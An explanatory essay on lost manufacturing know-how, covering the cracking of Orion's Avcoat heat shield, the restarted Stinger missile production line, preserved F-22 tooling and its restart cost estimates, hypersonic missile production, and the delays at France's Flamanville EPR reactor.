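NASA resumed production of Avcoat, the material used in Apollo's heat shield. Avcoat is ablative, meaning it chars and wears away during re-entry, which protects the capsule behind it. The Apollo shield was a honeycomb that workers filled with Avcoat one cell at a time. Orion, the capsule in which NASA now sends astronauts to the Moon, uses a modified version. The material's makers changed the recipe partly to comply with environmental rules introduced after Apollo.

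Orion's engineers kept the honeycomb at first. Sheridan (2014), in *Orion launch is trial by fire for Apollo-era heat shield*, described the shield on Orion's first test flight as basically the same as Apollo's. After the capsule came down, programme manager Mark Geyer said, "We know it worked," but he still wanted a closer look at the shield. The flight tested it less severely than a return from the Moon would have, because Orion came back from Earth orbit at a lower speed.

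Lockheed Martin, which leads the shield's development, then changed how workers applied the Avcoat. In an explanation quoted by the space journalist Leonard David, the company says workers had been filling 300,000 cells by hand, curing the material with heat and machining it to shape. Now they make just under 200 blocks in advance and bond them to the shield's carbon-fibre skin. This takes a quarter of the time and costs less.

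The new shield first flew around the Moon on Artemis I, an uncrewed mission that returned in December 2022. NASA OIG (2024), the agency's internal watchdog, reported that the shield had worn away differently than expected in more than 100 places. Pieces of charred material had broken off. Some of the cavities were over an inch deep, according to an Ars Technica article reposted in *SLS Raumschiff ORION Update-74* (2026). The cabin stayed at a comfortable temperature, and NASA concluded that a crew would have been safe, but nobody had predicted the damage.

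### How NASA found the cause

Investigators cut about 200 samples from the shield. According to NASA, they found that a few areas of Avcoat were permeable to gas, and that none of these areas had cracked or lost char. Engineers had identified the permeable areas before the flight without realising how much they mattered. Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, said the importance of permeability only became clear when the team looked at the undamaged parts, according to The Space Review.

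The explanation depends on Orion's skip entry, in which the capsule dipped into the upper atmosphere, used its lift to skip back out, and then came in again to land. This route lets a capsule fly further to reach a suitable landing site. When Avcoat is hot, it gives off gas and forms a layer of char that normally lets the gas escape. Between the two dips the heating eased, so char formed more slowly, but heat from the first dip was still building up inside the blocks and producing gas. In the impermeable areas the gas could not escape, and the pressure rose until the material cracked.

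Before the flight, NASA had tested the shield for skip entries at much higher heating rates than Orion experienced. At those rates the char formed quickly and let the gas out, so the samples performed well. But surviving strong heating did not guarantee that this material would survive weaker heating, as an engineer would naturally assume.

The investigators tested their explanation by trying to reproduce the damage. They ran 121 tests in eight campaigns, some in arc jets, which blast a sample with very hot gas. After NASA upgraded one of the arc jets to match the heating measured on Artemis I, impermeable Avcoat cracked on the ground as it had in flight. One test block contained a permeable section and an impermeable section, so both went through the same heating. An outside team under Paul Hill, a former NASA flight director, spent three months reviewing the investigation and agreed with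 its findings.

The heat shield for Orion's next flight was already on the capsule and had the same weakness. NASA considered replacing it with a more permeable one, but decided to keep it and bring Artemis II home on a steeper path without the skip. The decision was controversial, and *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, spent half a day reviewing the findings with outside experts before declaring "full confidence" in the shield.

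Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and landed on 10 April 2026. Its heat shield lost char in nine places, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). NASA (2026) said in October that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected. The safer route cut the distance Orion could fly after re-entry from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which left fewer places to land in bad weather. From Artemis III onwards, NASA plans to use more permeable Avcoat, which should allow the longer route again.

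### Forgotten know-how or deliberate change

The evidence suggests that the heat shield damage came mostly from changes that NASA and Lockheed Martin made on purpose, rather than from NASA forgetting how Apollo's engineers made heat shields. On Artemis I, permeable and impermeable Avcoat went through the same skip entry, and only the impermeable Avcoat cracked. On Artemis II, a shield of the same design took a different route home and suffered less than a tenth of the damage. Most of the damage therefore required both an impermeable material and a skip entry. Each comparison rests on a single flight, but NASA had predicted the improvement on Artemis II and found that the result matched its ground tests.

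The size of Orion's heat shield probably had little to do with its cracking. *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire* lists the shield as 16.5 feet across, which gives it about two-thirds more area than Apollo's. But the investigators reproduced the cracking in test blocks, so it does not require a large shield.

The reentry route also limits how much NASA can have forgotten. Artemis II returned on the type of path that Apollo capsules used, according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*. Apollo's engineers therefore had no flight that could teach them how Avcoat behaves in a skip like Orion's, so this was not knowledge that NASA later lost. The old method of making the shield had not been lost either. Workers filled a honeycomb by hand for the 2014 flight, more than four decades after the first Moon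 landing, and the shield worked.

Forgotten know-how could still have played a part. Apollo's hand-filled honeycomb may have let gas escape or held the char in place. If so, switching to blocks removed a protection nobody knew about, much as modern cleaning did with Fogbank. NASA could check this by exposing an Apollo-style honeycomb to the heating Artemis I experienced, but it mentions no such comparison in its account of the 121 tests. Without that comparison, the better-supported conclusion is that NASA changed a proven process and a proven route, kept the name of the material, and tested the new combination under the wrong conditions.

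### What engineers can learn from an old object

An object keeps properties that nobody thought worth recording, so the F-1 team could find the misplaced hole and measure clearances that no drawing gave accurately. But people still have to work out which properties matter. The Artemis I heat shield was unusually informative because investigators could compare the places where it had failed with the places where it hadn't, a comparison that a single F-1 in good condition doesn't allow.

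Old hardware can also mislead, because it changes with age. NIST, the American standards institute, reports that conservators studying F-1 engines recovered from the Atlantic found many turbine blades fragile to the touch and much lighter than they should have been. Decades in seawater had damaged them, so a specification based on one of these blades would include the damage.

The steps used to make an object are even harder to recover. An engineer can see that a weld on an F-1 is excellent without learning how the welder made it or how many practice pieces came first. Heat shields pose a similar problem because researchers have usually seen them only before and after use, as Tomaswick (2026) notes in *X-Rays and AI Reveal How Spacecraft Heat Shields Burn in Real Time*. A team from NASA and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has now used X-rays to watch the material break down as it burns,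 which required a new experiment and a powerful X-ray source.

Surviving engines are also a biased sample, since most of them passed their tests and engines that exploded on the stand left little to scan. Rocketdyne fired single F-1s 2,771 times during development and production, and its engineers learned from the failures how far a part could depart from the design before it caused trouble. Without that knowledge, someone copying a surviving F-1 would have to reproduce every dimension as closely as possible, including many that never mattered, or pay for new tests to find out which ones did.

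## Restarting a stopped production line: the Stinger missile and the F-22 fighter

The Stinger, which entered service in 1981, is a heat-seeking missile that one soldier can fire from the shoulder at low-flying aircraft. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States began sending Stingers from its own stocks, eventually more than 3,000, and that year the Army needed more. The United States had not bought a new one for 18 years. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, explains that the stocks were full, the Army was extending the life of its old missiles, and it was planning a replacement.

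The Army ordered more Stingers within weeks. Congress's emergency funding arrived on 1 May 2022, and before the end of the month Raytheon, which makes the missile, had a $624 million contract. According to GovCon Wire, the contract covered 1,300 missiles, engineering support, test equipment and work on obsolete components, all due to be completed by 30 June 2026.

In June 2023 Wes Kremer, Raytheon's president, said it would take about 30 months for Stingers to start coming off the line, mostly because the company had to set up the factory and train its employees. Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* reports that the company had brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new ones, using blueprints dating from the Carter administration. Staff were also fetching test equipment from warehouses and, as Kremer put it, "blowing the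 spider webs off". Raytheon could not speed up production with automation, because that would have meant redesigning the missile's seeker and putting the weapon through a long certification process. So workers were still fitting the nose cone by hand, as their predecessors had four decades earlier.

The first estimate was that production could resume in 2023. Loidolt reported in December 2025 that neither the Pentagon nor Raytheon expected the missiles ordered in May 2022 to arrive before the middle of 2026. On 7 July 2026 Raytheon (2026) announced that it was working to double Stinger production, with guidance sections made by the German company Diehl Defence and a final assembly line in the Netherlands. The announcement included no production figures and no delivery date for the 2022 order. Forecast International's *Sustaining the Stinger*, published the same month, still described a supply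 backlog. An Army spokesperson had earlier expected production to reach 60 missiles a month by 2025 (Selinger, *Stinger missile production to rise 50% by 2025, US Army says*), but it is unclear from Raytheon's announcement whether the line ever reached that rate.

### Skills, parts and capacity

The story of old men teaching from old drawings has been extended to software in a 2026 essay. Kremer exaggerated, however, when he said the Stinger had been "out of production for 20 years". Inside Defense reported that in April 2022 Greg Hayes, the chief executive of Raytheon's parent company, told investors that production was continuing at low levels for a foreign customer. Loidolt found that the line had started and stopped seven times to fill foreign orders before the Ukraine order. In July 2021, seven months before Russia invaded Ukraine, Raytheon won a Stinger production contract worth $320.7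 million, according to MilitaryLeak (2021). Defense Daily called the May 2022 contract the first production order since 2005, which can only be right if it means the first for American forces.

The Army's own target implies that the line was fairly busy. If 60 missiles a month was an increase of 50%, the earlier rate was 40. At 40 a month, 1,300 missiles would occupy the whole line for almost 33 months, even if Raytheon made none for anyone else. Some of the long wait was therefore ordinary arithmetic: a small factory had a large order. (The spokesperson may have meant what the line could make and not what it was making, in which case there was more idle capacity than this suggests.)

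Missing parts were a bigger problem, which retired engineers could not solve with their knowledge alone. One part of the infrared and ultraviolet detector assembly in the seeker, which finds and follows the target, was no longer on the market. The Army had engineers design a new assembly with the same physical and functional characteristics, which then needed a series of qualification tests. Raytheon would use up its remaining old detectors in the meantime, and the Army expected the first missiles with the new ones in 2026. Hayes said the company was also redesigning circuit cards.

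Production knowledge in the broad sense includes suppliers, so Raytheon had lost some of it when the part disappeared, but this loss was not a case of forgetting. Electronics companies discontinue old components because their other customers have moved on, and they would have done so even if every Stinger worker had stayed. The remedies don't depend on anyone's memory either. A manufacturer can buy a lifetime's supply before the part disappears or pay for a redesign afterwards.

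A shortage of rocket motors also held up production. The manufacturer lacked capacity, but it had never stopped making them. L3Harris (2024) says its subsidiary Aerojet Rocketdyne had been making Stinger motors for decades, for foreign sales and for the Army's programme to extend the life of old missiles.

Loidolt, a researcher at the National Defense University, compared the Stinger with three other Army-managed guided weapons that the United States gave to Ukraine. Between 2022 and 2024, production of the PAC-3 MSE, a Patriot air defence interceptor, more than doubled, and production of GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket, rose 40%. Production of the Javelin anti-tank missile rose only 14%, and Stinger production stagnated. The Army signed contracts quickly for all four, so slow contracting in 2022 cannot explain the differences.

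Loidolt attributes them to the Army's purchases before the war. The Army had ordered over 1,000 PAC-3 MSE interceptors between 2015 and 2021, and the manufacturer had begun enlarging its factory in 2019. The programme's managers also had a schedule for redesigning the missile as its parts became obsolete. Orders for GMLRS had risen and fallen sharply, but the Army and foreign buyers had still bought over 26,000 of the rockets between 2017 and 2021. Loidolt thinks these purchases probably let managers find problems early. The managers stockpiled guidance chips for the rest of the rocket's production life and brought in a second supplier of motors.

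The Javelin is the most useful comparison for judging how much forgetting mattered. Its makers had never stopped producing it, though Loidolt describes the lines as only minimally active before the war. They still struggled to make more because they were short of rocket motors, workers, tools and test equipment. A Stinger line kept running at the same low rate would probably have struggled too. Loidolt also cites a Pentagon mobilization exercise from 1982, when the Stinger was new and its makers were in practice. Officials concluded from it that a six-month push would barely raise weapons production, because specialized equipment was scarce and parts took time to obtain.

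The comparison covers only four weapons, and Loidolt says they are not a random sample. Regular missile purchases also pay for several things at once, including practised workers, stocks of parts and new buildings, so the comparison cannot isolate the value of practice.

Contracting for the new Stingers took about three weeks. Kremer estimated 30 months for setting up the factory and training people, without separating the two. The redesigned detector was due in 2026. Workers can train while engineers redesign a part, so the delay depends on whichever job takes longer. If Kremer was counting from the order in May 2022, the factory and its workers would have been ready in November 2024, and lost skill explains none of the wait after that. If he was counting from his interview, they would have been ready in December 2025, close to the date for the new detector, and it is much harder to say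 which job caused the delay. Either way, even an experienced workforce would have run out of old detectors before the new ones were ready, unless the remaining stock was large. The lack of parts looks like the main cause of the delay, followed by limited capacity.

Raytheon really had lost skill, however. Loidolt reports that most of the people who could assemble a Stinger by hand had retired. Raytheon could still phone some of them, but after another decade without American orders it might not have been able to.

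The years without American orders probably also made the parts problem worse. Engineers on a busy line have to replace obsolete parts too, which is why the GMLRS programme needed to update its guidance set at the end of 2023, but they can make such changes one at a time. For the Stinger's occasional production runs, foreign customers had supplied many of the rare old components, and Raytheon's engineers had a backlog of changes to make together.

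### What the Air Force kept of the F-22

The makers of the F-22 had a chance to prepare for a restart, a chance the Stinger's makers never took. The F-22 is a stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin. The Air Force once hoped for 750, but in April 2009 the Secretary of Defense announced that production would end at 187. Many in Congress and the Air Force thought this was a mistake, and Congress required a plan for storing the tools in case the decision was reversed. The Air Force asked the research organization RAND to prepare the plan, and the result was *Retaining F-22A Tooling* (2011).

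RAND counted about 39,700 tools made specially for the F-22, from large frames that hold parts of the aircraft in line to small hand tools. The Air Force needed roughly 30,000 of them anyway to make spare parts and repair damaged aircraft. The other 9,800 had cost $194 million to buy. RAND estimated that wrapping, packing and moving them would cost $17 million, and storing them would cost about $150,000 a year. The estimate was low because the tools could be stored outdoors in shipping containers. By December 2011, when the last F-22 left the factory, workers were sending more than 30,000 tools to an Army depot in the dry high desert of northern California, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design.

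The Air Force also paid Lockheed Martin to record how people did the work. The company's "smart books" held work instructions, tool lists, workers' shortcuts and videos of difficult procedures. Some even showed how to hold a tool for the best result. The aim was to capture tacit knowledge while the people who had it were still doing the work, which nobody had done for Fogbank. Rocketdyne's interviewers had asked F-1 workers what they remembered, but video can also record habits that workers would never think to mention. It cannot show how hard a worker is pressing, and viewers may not know which movements matter. RAND called the value of smart books "largely an open question" and assumed in its estimates that they would save nothing.

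The Air Force denied that it was storing anything for a restart and said the tools were there to support the existing fleet. Some officials on the project described their task differently. In DVIDS's *Ensuring success of the F-22 Raptor*, Brian Walburn of the Defense Contract Management Agency says the government should be able to find the right containers, ship them and "start production again quickly".

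### Two estimates of a restart

RAND estimated the cost of 75 more F-22s under three scenarios, in 2010 dollars. Each aircraft would have cost $183 million if production had continued without a break, and $222 million after a quick restart, with a gap of 9 to 18 months at many sites. After a full shutdown and a restart in about 2013, each would have cost $233 million. That is $50 million more than with continuous production, or about $3.7 billion more for the order.

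Loss of learning accounted for most of the cost of a restart. Workers who build the same aircraft year after year need fewer hours for each one, and their suppliers' costs fall similarly. RAND expected a production gap to undo much of this learning by doing. The slow first years of a restarted line, with five aircraft and then ten, added roughly another $700 million. By comparison, RAND put the cost of getting ready to build anything at $307 million, which included moving the tools back, hiring and training staff, and retesting suppliers' parts. Unpacking, cleaning and aligning all the tools made up $74 million of this. The Air Force could store the tools cheaply, but that would not prevent the loss of learning.

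These figures depend on strong assumptions. RAND had no F-22 restart to observe, so it inferred the loss of learning from the average of earlier aircraft programmes that had stopped and restarted. It also assumed that the length of the gap made little difference, although studies of Liberty ships and the TriStar airliner treat forgetting as continuing month by month. RAND warned that the true cost of the 75 aircraft could be several billion dollars higher or lower, depending on how much learning survived.

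The Air Force made its own estimate in 2016, when Congress asked again. The estimated cost of preparing to build had risen from $307 million to almost $9.9 billion. Rogoway and Trevithick (2018) published the report in *Here's The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret* after obtaining it under freedom of information law.

| Cost of preparing for a restart, in millions of dollars | RAND, 2011 | Air Force, 2016 |
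|---|---|---|
| Tools | 74 | 228 |
| Requalifying suppliers, parts and materials | 134 | 1,218 |
| Redesigning four subsystems | – | 5,768 |
| Hiring and training | 70 | – |
| Planning and facilities | 29 | – |
| Other restart costs | – | 1,156 |
| Additional government costs | – | 1,498 |
| Total | 307 | 9,869 |

A dash means the estimate had no separate figure for that item. RAND's estimate is in 2010 dollars and assumes 75 aircraft, while the Air Force's is in 2016 dollars and assumes 194, so the columns are only roughly comparable. But inflation and a larger order fall far short of explaining a thirtyfold increase.

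Redesign made up 58% of the Air Force's total. The four subsystems were the radar and the engine, neither of which was still in production, the software, and an allowance for whatever else turned out to need replacing. About 95% of the production tools were still available, and getting them ready accounted for just over 2% of the total. As with the Stinger, the most expensive obstacle was that things the manufacturer used to buy or make were no longer available. This was true of the F-22 even though the government had taken care of nearly everything it owned.

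The Air Force expected to pay between $206 million and $216 million for each aircraft, and $50.3 billion for the whole programme. That total works out to about $259 million for each of the 194 aircraft, including the preparation. The first deliveries would have come in the mid-to-late 2020s, according to the report, as quoted in The National Interest's *A New Report Reveals Why There Won't Be Any 'New' F-22 Raptors* (2018). Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22* reported that Heather Wilson, then Secretary of the Air Force, called a restart "very expensive" and said there were no plans for one.

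The estimate may have been too high. The study cost only about $37,000 and relied heavily on RAND's work. Throughout the study, the Air Force worried that new F-22s would take money from the F-35, a newer fighter it was already buying, and Rogoway and Trevithick think it had settled on the answer before the study began. Some of the redesign might also have improved the aircraft, in which case part of the estimate was for an upgrade rather than for the effects of having stopped production. Lockheed Martin, which had an interest in a low estimate, said in 2011 that restarting the line would cost under $200 million. RAND had less to gain from either answer, and its figure was closer to the company's, but it was for a restart after about two and a half years, and much more of the supply chain had gone by 2016.

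### The price of keeping a choice open

Spending $17 million to store the tools was like buying a financial option with no fixed purchase price. It preserved the chance to restart production later, but the cost of restarting rose while the tools sat in their containers. The tools were also a much smaller part of what a restart would need than the number of containers suggests. Storing them was still sensible, because they might be needed for an unexpected repair, and with only 187 aircraft each one matters.

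Keeping the workers in practice and the suppliers in business would have meant continuing to buy aircraft. RAND's *Ending F-22A Production* considered this option, called "warm" production, in which the factory makes a few aircraft while the government decides. The last four F-22s cost $153 million each, so even four a year would have cost over $600 million. That is about 4,000 times the yearly cost of storing the production-only tools, although the Air Force would have received aircraft for the money.

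Paying to preserve a few scarce skills could also have been worthwhile. One supplier, GKN Chem-tronics, used electron beams to weld parts of the F-22's fuselage in a plant that had no other customer. GKN thought that keeping this work going for a year and a half would cost about $30 million, and that recreating and requalifying it after closing the plant would take four to five years. That wait could have delayed every new aircraft unless another welding company had qualified sooner.

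The choice was closer at a research reactor belonging to the University of California, Davis, where staff used neutrons to look for flaws inside a titanium part of the rudder. No other American reactor had room for the part. Keeping the key people for a year would have cost about $300,000. Letting them go and retraining staff later would have cost about $175,000 and taken 12 to 18 months. A manager who expected a restart soon would have paid the extra $125,000 to avoid that delay, while one who doubted a restart would happen could save money by waiting.

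### A missile nobody had made before

A new production line can have much the same problems as a restarted one. The Navy and the Army are jointly developing a hypersonic missile (one that travels at least five times as fast as sound), which the Navy calls Conventional Prompt Strike. GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (July 2026) found that Lockheed Martin's plant could make at most six or seven a year, against a target of twelve. Forgetting how to make this missile in quantity can't explain the shortfall, because nobody had done it before.

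One cause was poor instructions. Officials told GAO that the company had written them largely as engineering specifications, which workers fresh from high school or vocational school could not reasonably have understood. An earlier GAO assessment, quoted in Sandboxx's *Military still faces delays in its hypersonic weapon programs*, found that "missing, inconsistent, and unclear work standards" had helped delay the Army's second battery of the missiles by at least six months. Workers also received incomplete kits of parts, so they borrowed from the kits for other missiles and sometimes had to take a half-built missile apart. Many workers left. The company had recently expanded its manufacturing staff from about 60 to 80, but Army officials said a new worker needed about a year to be able to work alone.

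Several of these difficulties could be mistaken for forgetting if they occurred on a restarted line. A new plant can need a year to train each worker, for example, so the time Raytheon spent on training for the Stinger is poor evidence of lost knowledge. A better test would be whether workers needed more hours to build each missile after the gap in production than before it, with the same parts and at a similar rate.

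The hypersonic missile is an imperfect comparison for the Stinger. It costs about $67 million, against roughly $480,000 for each Stinger in the 2022 order, and it has to survive far greater heat. No factory has yet met the missile's target of twelve a year, whereas Raytheon knew that people had once built Stingers in large numbers. That knowledge alone should make a restart easier than a first start, and Raytheon could also ask retirees for help.

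GAO's findings suggest that before a company closes a line, it should record how workers build the product as well as the product's specifications. The hypersonic missile's engineers had specified it in detail, but workers still could not build it at the planned rate from those specifications. A company that stored only its specifications would leave its successors with a similar problem. The F-22's smart books were at least meant for the people who would have to do the job, and they included shortcuts and films of hands at work.

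## The Flamanville reactor and France's lost practice in building nuclear plants

France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, and it built most of them in about two decades. It began work on the last of that generation, Civaux 2, in April 1991. It did not start another until December 2007, when builders poured the first concrete for Flamanville 3 on the Normandy coast. Électricité de France (EDF), the state-controlled utility, expected the new reactor to be running in June 2012, but it first supplied the grid on 21 December 2024.

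Villani and Longuet (2019), in *Les soudures de l'EPR de Flamanville*, recall that parliament's science and technology office worried as early as 1991 about what would happen to the industry's skills if it built no new reactors. In 1998 the office warned of an "industrial catastrophe". EDF had more generating capacity than it needed, so it had little commercial reason to build. It wanted a new reactor in the early 2000s partly to keep the industry in practice until about 2020, when EDF's oldest plants would start to reach the end of their planned lives. Unlike the US Army with the Stinger, EDF was paying to keep skills in use, but it started late.

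Civaux 2 took 98 months to reach fuel loading, so people were still working on it in 1999. But designers, forges and foundation crews do most of their work early in a project, so they had probably gone several years longer than the electricians without a new reactor.

### Costs and dates

In May 2006 EDF estimated that the Flamanville reactor would cost €3.3 billion to build, in 2005 prices. Its latest figure is €13.2 billion, in 2015 prices. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, calculated in *La filière EPR* (2022) that the construction cost had grown 3.3 times and the construction time 3.5 times. Both rose further afterwards.

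These figures cover only engineering and contracts. Interest, spare parts, the first load of fuel and other owner's costs bring the total to €20.4 billion in 2015 prices, or €23.7 billion in 2023 prices, according to the Cour des comptes' *La filière EPR* (2025). EDF's total is about €1.1 billion lower, largely because it leaves out some of the interest. The €23.7 billion total is not directly comparable with the original €3.3 billion, which covers only construction and is in 2005 prices.

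The reactor entered commercial operation in the first half of 2026. On 26 September EDF was due to shut it down for nearly a year for its first full inspection, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026). The work includes replacing the reactor vessel's lid, forged in 2006. In 2010 the lid's manufacturer found defects in 80% of the welds that attach fittings to it, and in 2014 tests showed too much carbon in parts of the steel. The regulator allowed EDF to use the lid only for a limited time. Laponche and Labrousse (2026) add in *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid* that in 2005, the year before the forge made the lid, the regulator had told EDF about serious quality problems there.

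### What Folz found

In July 2019 EDF's chief executive asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to explain the delays. Folz interviewed about seventy people and visited the site. In his report that October, *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019), he called the project a failure for EDF.

Folz found that skills had been widely lost because experienced specialists had retired and others had not used what they knew. Maintaining dozens of running reactors had not kept people in practice at building new ones. EDF had become worse at managing large projects, and its engineers sometimes set requirements that nobody could meet, such as the flatness of the foundation slab and the steel lining above it. The heavy-component factory at Chalon-Saint-Marcel had gone through a long period with too little work, then a string of serious incidents. Inspectors had so much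 paperwork that they overlooked the manual work they were supposed to check.

He singled out welding. The brackets for the crane above the reactor passed inspection but were later found to have many defective welds. Another company had to make a new set that was easier to weld, which delayed the work by more than a year. But other industries use these ordinary welds too, and France was short of qualified welders generally, so the pause in building reactors can't fully explain the defects.

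Most of Folz's report is about other causes. When builders poured the first concrete, EDF's managers believed that engineers had done 40% of the design work. They expected the whole job to take 5 million hours, and it took more than 20 million. Engineers made about 4,500 design changes during construction, so workers had to redo things they had already installed. Until 2015, the people who ran the project all had other jobs as well. EDF also signed fixed-price contracts based on quantities that were much too low. The length of pipe in one contract rose by 140%, and some suppliers renegotiated their contracts up to ten times. Several suppliers were reluctant to hire or invest for the project because they saw no further reactors to build.

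Flamanville 3 was late partly because its schedule was too short. EDF had allowed 54 months, although Paluel 1, the first of an earlier series, had taken 100. Chooz B1, the first of the last series before Flamanville, took 142 months to reach fuel loading, and Flamanville 3 took 197. The new reactor was therefore about twelve years behind schedule but took less than five years longer than Chooz B1, which was built by people with recent practice. The comparison is rough, because Flamanville 3 needed 1.8 times as much concrete as the earlier design and EDF may have been in no hurry to finish Chooz. Still, EDF could have seen from its own records, without anyone's tacit knowledge, that 54 months was too short.

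When the estimated cost stood at about €10.5 billion, EDF also tried to divide the increase by cause. Folz's separate percentages for contracts and engineering, when combined, attribute about 33% of the increase to larger quantities and added work, 31% to mishaps and the difficulty of building the first of a kind, 22% to delay and 14% to regulation. The effects of lost skill must fall within the mishap and delay categories, which total 53%, but so must those of bad luck, bad management and the novelty of the design. Lost skill therefore probably explains well under half of the increase up to that point, unless lack of practice also caused EDF to underestimate the quantities. Folz thought the division imprecise and sometimes arbitrary, and he attributed most of the later increases to mishaps and delay.

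### The steam-line welds

The most expensive single failure concerned the four pipes that carry steam from the reactor to the turbine. EDF had decided to build them to a standard called break preclusion, although regulations did not require it for these pipes. The standard calls for a pipe made so well that a break is extremely unlikely, so the designer doesn't have to plan for the consequences of one. EDF and its supplier Framatome (called Areva NP for most of the project) proposed tougher requirements than the industry's ordinary code, including that the metal should absorb at least 100 joules in an impact test.

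The regulator's timeline, ASN's *Chronologie de fabrication et de traitement des écarts des soudures des traversées*, shows that a subcontractor in Nancy began welding in October 2012 without the break preclusion requirements, which Framatome had not passed on. A year later the subcontractor found that some test pieces did not meet even the ordinary code. In July 2015 Framatome realised that the results also failed the stricter break preclusion requirements, and informed EDF. Workers kept installing the pipes until February 2016. EDF told ASN in January 2017, and when inspectors visited the site a month later, the company welding there still did not have the requirements. The public found out in early 2018, according to *Réacteur EPR Flamanville-3* (Besnard and Marignac, 2019).

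The problem affected all 66 welds on the steam lines. About 40% of them also had manufacturing defects that the final checks had missed. EDF agreed in 2018 to redo most of them, but eight lay between the two walls of the reactor building and were very hard to reach. EDF first tried to show that these eight were good enough as they were. In June 2019 it offered to repair them in 2024, after the reactor had started. ASN refused because EDF's case for waiting relied on a break being extremely unlikely, and nobody could still assume that given the poor workmanship.

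EDF then postponed fuel loading from the end of 2019 to the end of 2022. The Cour des comptes puts the cost of repairing the eight welds at about €1.5 billion, in 2015 prices.

Much of this delay came from how EDF responded to the fault and had little to do with anyone's skill at welding. Bernard Doroszczuk, who chaired ASN, told the parliamentary hearing that a similar fault was found in 2010 at Olkiluoto, the Finnish site of another reactor of the same type. The builders there replaced the parts immediately and finished in less than a year. In his view, EDF discovered its own problem at the same stage of construction, in 2015, but French companies had got into the habit of justifying defects instead of repairing them. Xavier Ursat of EDF denied that the company had been gambling. He said senior managers learned only in 2017 that the fault was systematic, and that the failure to deal with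 it in 2015 came from isolated technical decisions.

As with Fogbank, people disagreed about how far lost skill was to blame. Ursat thought it was one cause among several. Doroszczuk agreed that the industry's experience had weakened, but noted that the standard was not new in practice, since welders had reached it at Civaux. Philippe Braidy of Framatome said that because of experience with the earlier reactors, his company had believed the ordinary code was enough to reach the required quality. If he is right, the old welders had routinely done better than the code demanded, and Framatome passed on the code without the unrecognised knowledge that had made their welds so good. But a requirement in Framatome's contract with EDF was also missing from its contract with the subcontractor, a mistake that even a company with excellent welders could make. Yves Marignac, an independent expert, objected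 at the hearing that Braidy had still not explained this omission.

The subcontractor's work also fell short of the ordinary code's rules, so a clearer contract would not have prevented all the problems. ASN's *Écarts affectant les soudures des tuyauteries principales d'évacuation de la vapeur* (2019) lists unsuitable filler metal, incomplete testing of the welding procedure, and test pieces made late and under unrepresentative conditions.

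### The same reactor in China

Flamanville 3 is an EPR, a reactor type that French and German engineers designed together in the 1990s. Chinese builders started two EPRs at Taishan almost two years after the French started Flamanville 3, and they finished both reactors years before the French finished theirs.

| Reactor | First concrete | Planned months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | October 2005 | 48 | 210 |
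| Flamanville 3, France | December 2007 | 54 | about 220 |
| Taishan 1, China | October 2009 | 52 | 110 |
| Taishan 2, China | April 2010 | 52 | 113 |

Construction times are given in months from first concrete to commercial operation. The two Taishan reactors together cost about €12.4 billion at the October 2019 exchange rate, roughly what EDF then expected to pay for the single reactor at Flamanville. Wages and prices differ so much between China and France that construction times are a better basis for comparison than costs.

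China had been building reactors continuously for about twenty years and had several other sites under construction at the same time. Folz thought this had maintained and even enlarged its supply of skilled people, especially welders. Taishan took about as long to build as Paluel 1 did when France was building steadily. Both facts fit the idea that an industry in practice needs eight to ten years to build a large new reactor, and that one out of practice needs far longer.

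But Taishan had other advantages. Its engineers could use several years of design work and experience from Finland and France. The site was spacious, while Flamanville's builders were squeezed between a cliff and two running reactors. When a part failed at the first Taishan reactor, workers could take one from the second. Folz gave the most weight to continuity among the people in charge, who were on site from the beginning, hardly changed, and went on to run the plant. French manufacturers also had to adapt to new rules for pressure equipment, and the meaning of those rules was still in dispute years into the project. Judging by EDF's figures, though, regulation seems to have caused only a modest part of the extra cost.

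Hinkley Point C in England helps to separate some of these explanations. EDF is building two EPRs there and can draw on experience from all the earlier ones, but Britain has not been building reactors continuously. In January 2024 EDF expected construction to take 120 to 144 months from the completion of the foundation slab. Taishan took less time than that even counting from first concrete, which comes earlier. Experience from earlier sites and building in pairs were evidently not enough to match the Chinese times. However, the pandemic, Brexit and changes for the British regulator also slowed Hinkley Point, so it does not prove that continuous practice was what was missing.

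Taishan had problems too. Both reactors took more than twice as long as planned and went about 60% over budget. Damage to the fuel's metal casing shut the first reactor for a year from July 2021, and its output stayed low until the end of 2023. The Cour des comptes says that a flaw in the design of the vessel's base, common to all EPRs, may have been partly responsible. If so, Chinese building skill could not have prevented the trouble, but it still shows that building a reactor quickly does not ensure that it will run well.

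### Rebuilding skills through a series

After the Folz report, the French government gave EDF a month to produce a plan for dealing with problems such as the skills shortage, according to World Nuclear News' *Minister calls for EDF to revive French nuclear industry*. In February 2022 it announced six new reactors, which EDF is to build in pairs at Penly, Gravelines and Bugey, with an option for eight more. Building reactors in a series lets workers repeat a job while they still remember it. It also gives suppliers the prospect of further contracts, which some at Flamanville lacked when EDF needed them to hire or invest.

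The new design, the EPR2, is meant to be easier to build. It has one containment wall instead of two, three sets of safety systems instead of four, and 66% fewer kinds of door. Simplifying makes sense after Flamanville, but Folz had advised against changing the EPR substantially, because EDF would then lose hard-won experience and have to build a first-of-a-kind reactor again. The Cour des comptes thinks the pair at Penly will be first-of-a-kind reactors.

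Staffing is the larger difficulty. The industry has about 200,000 jobs and expects to need another 100,000 recruits by 2033. Training programmes have begun, but the auditors judged in January 2025 that the effort was still insufficient.

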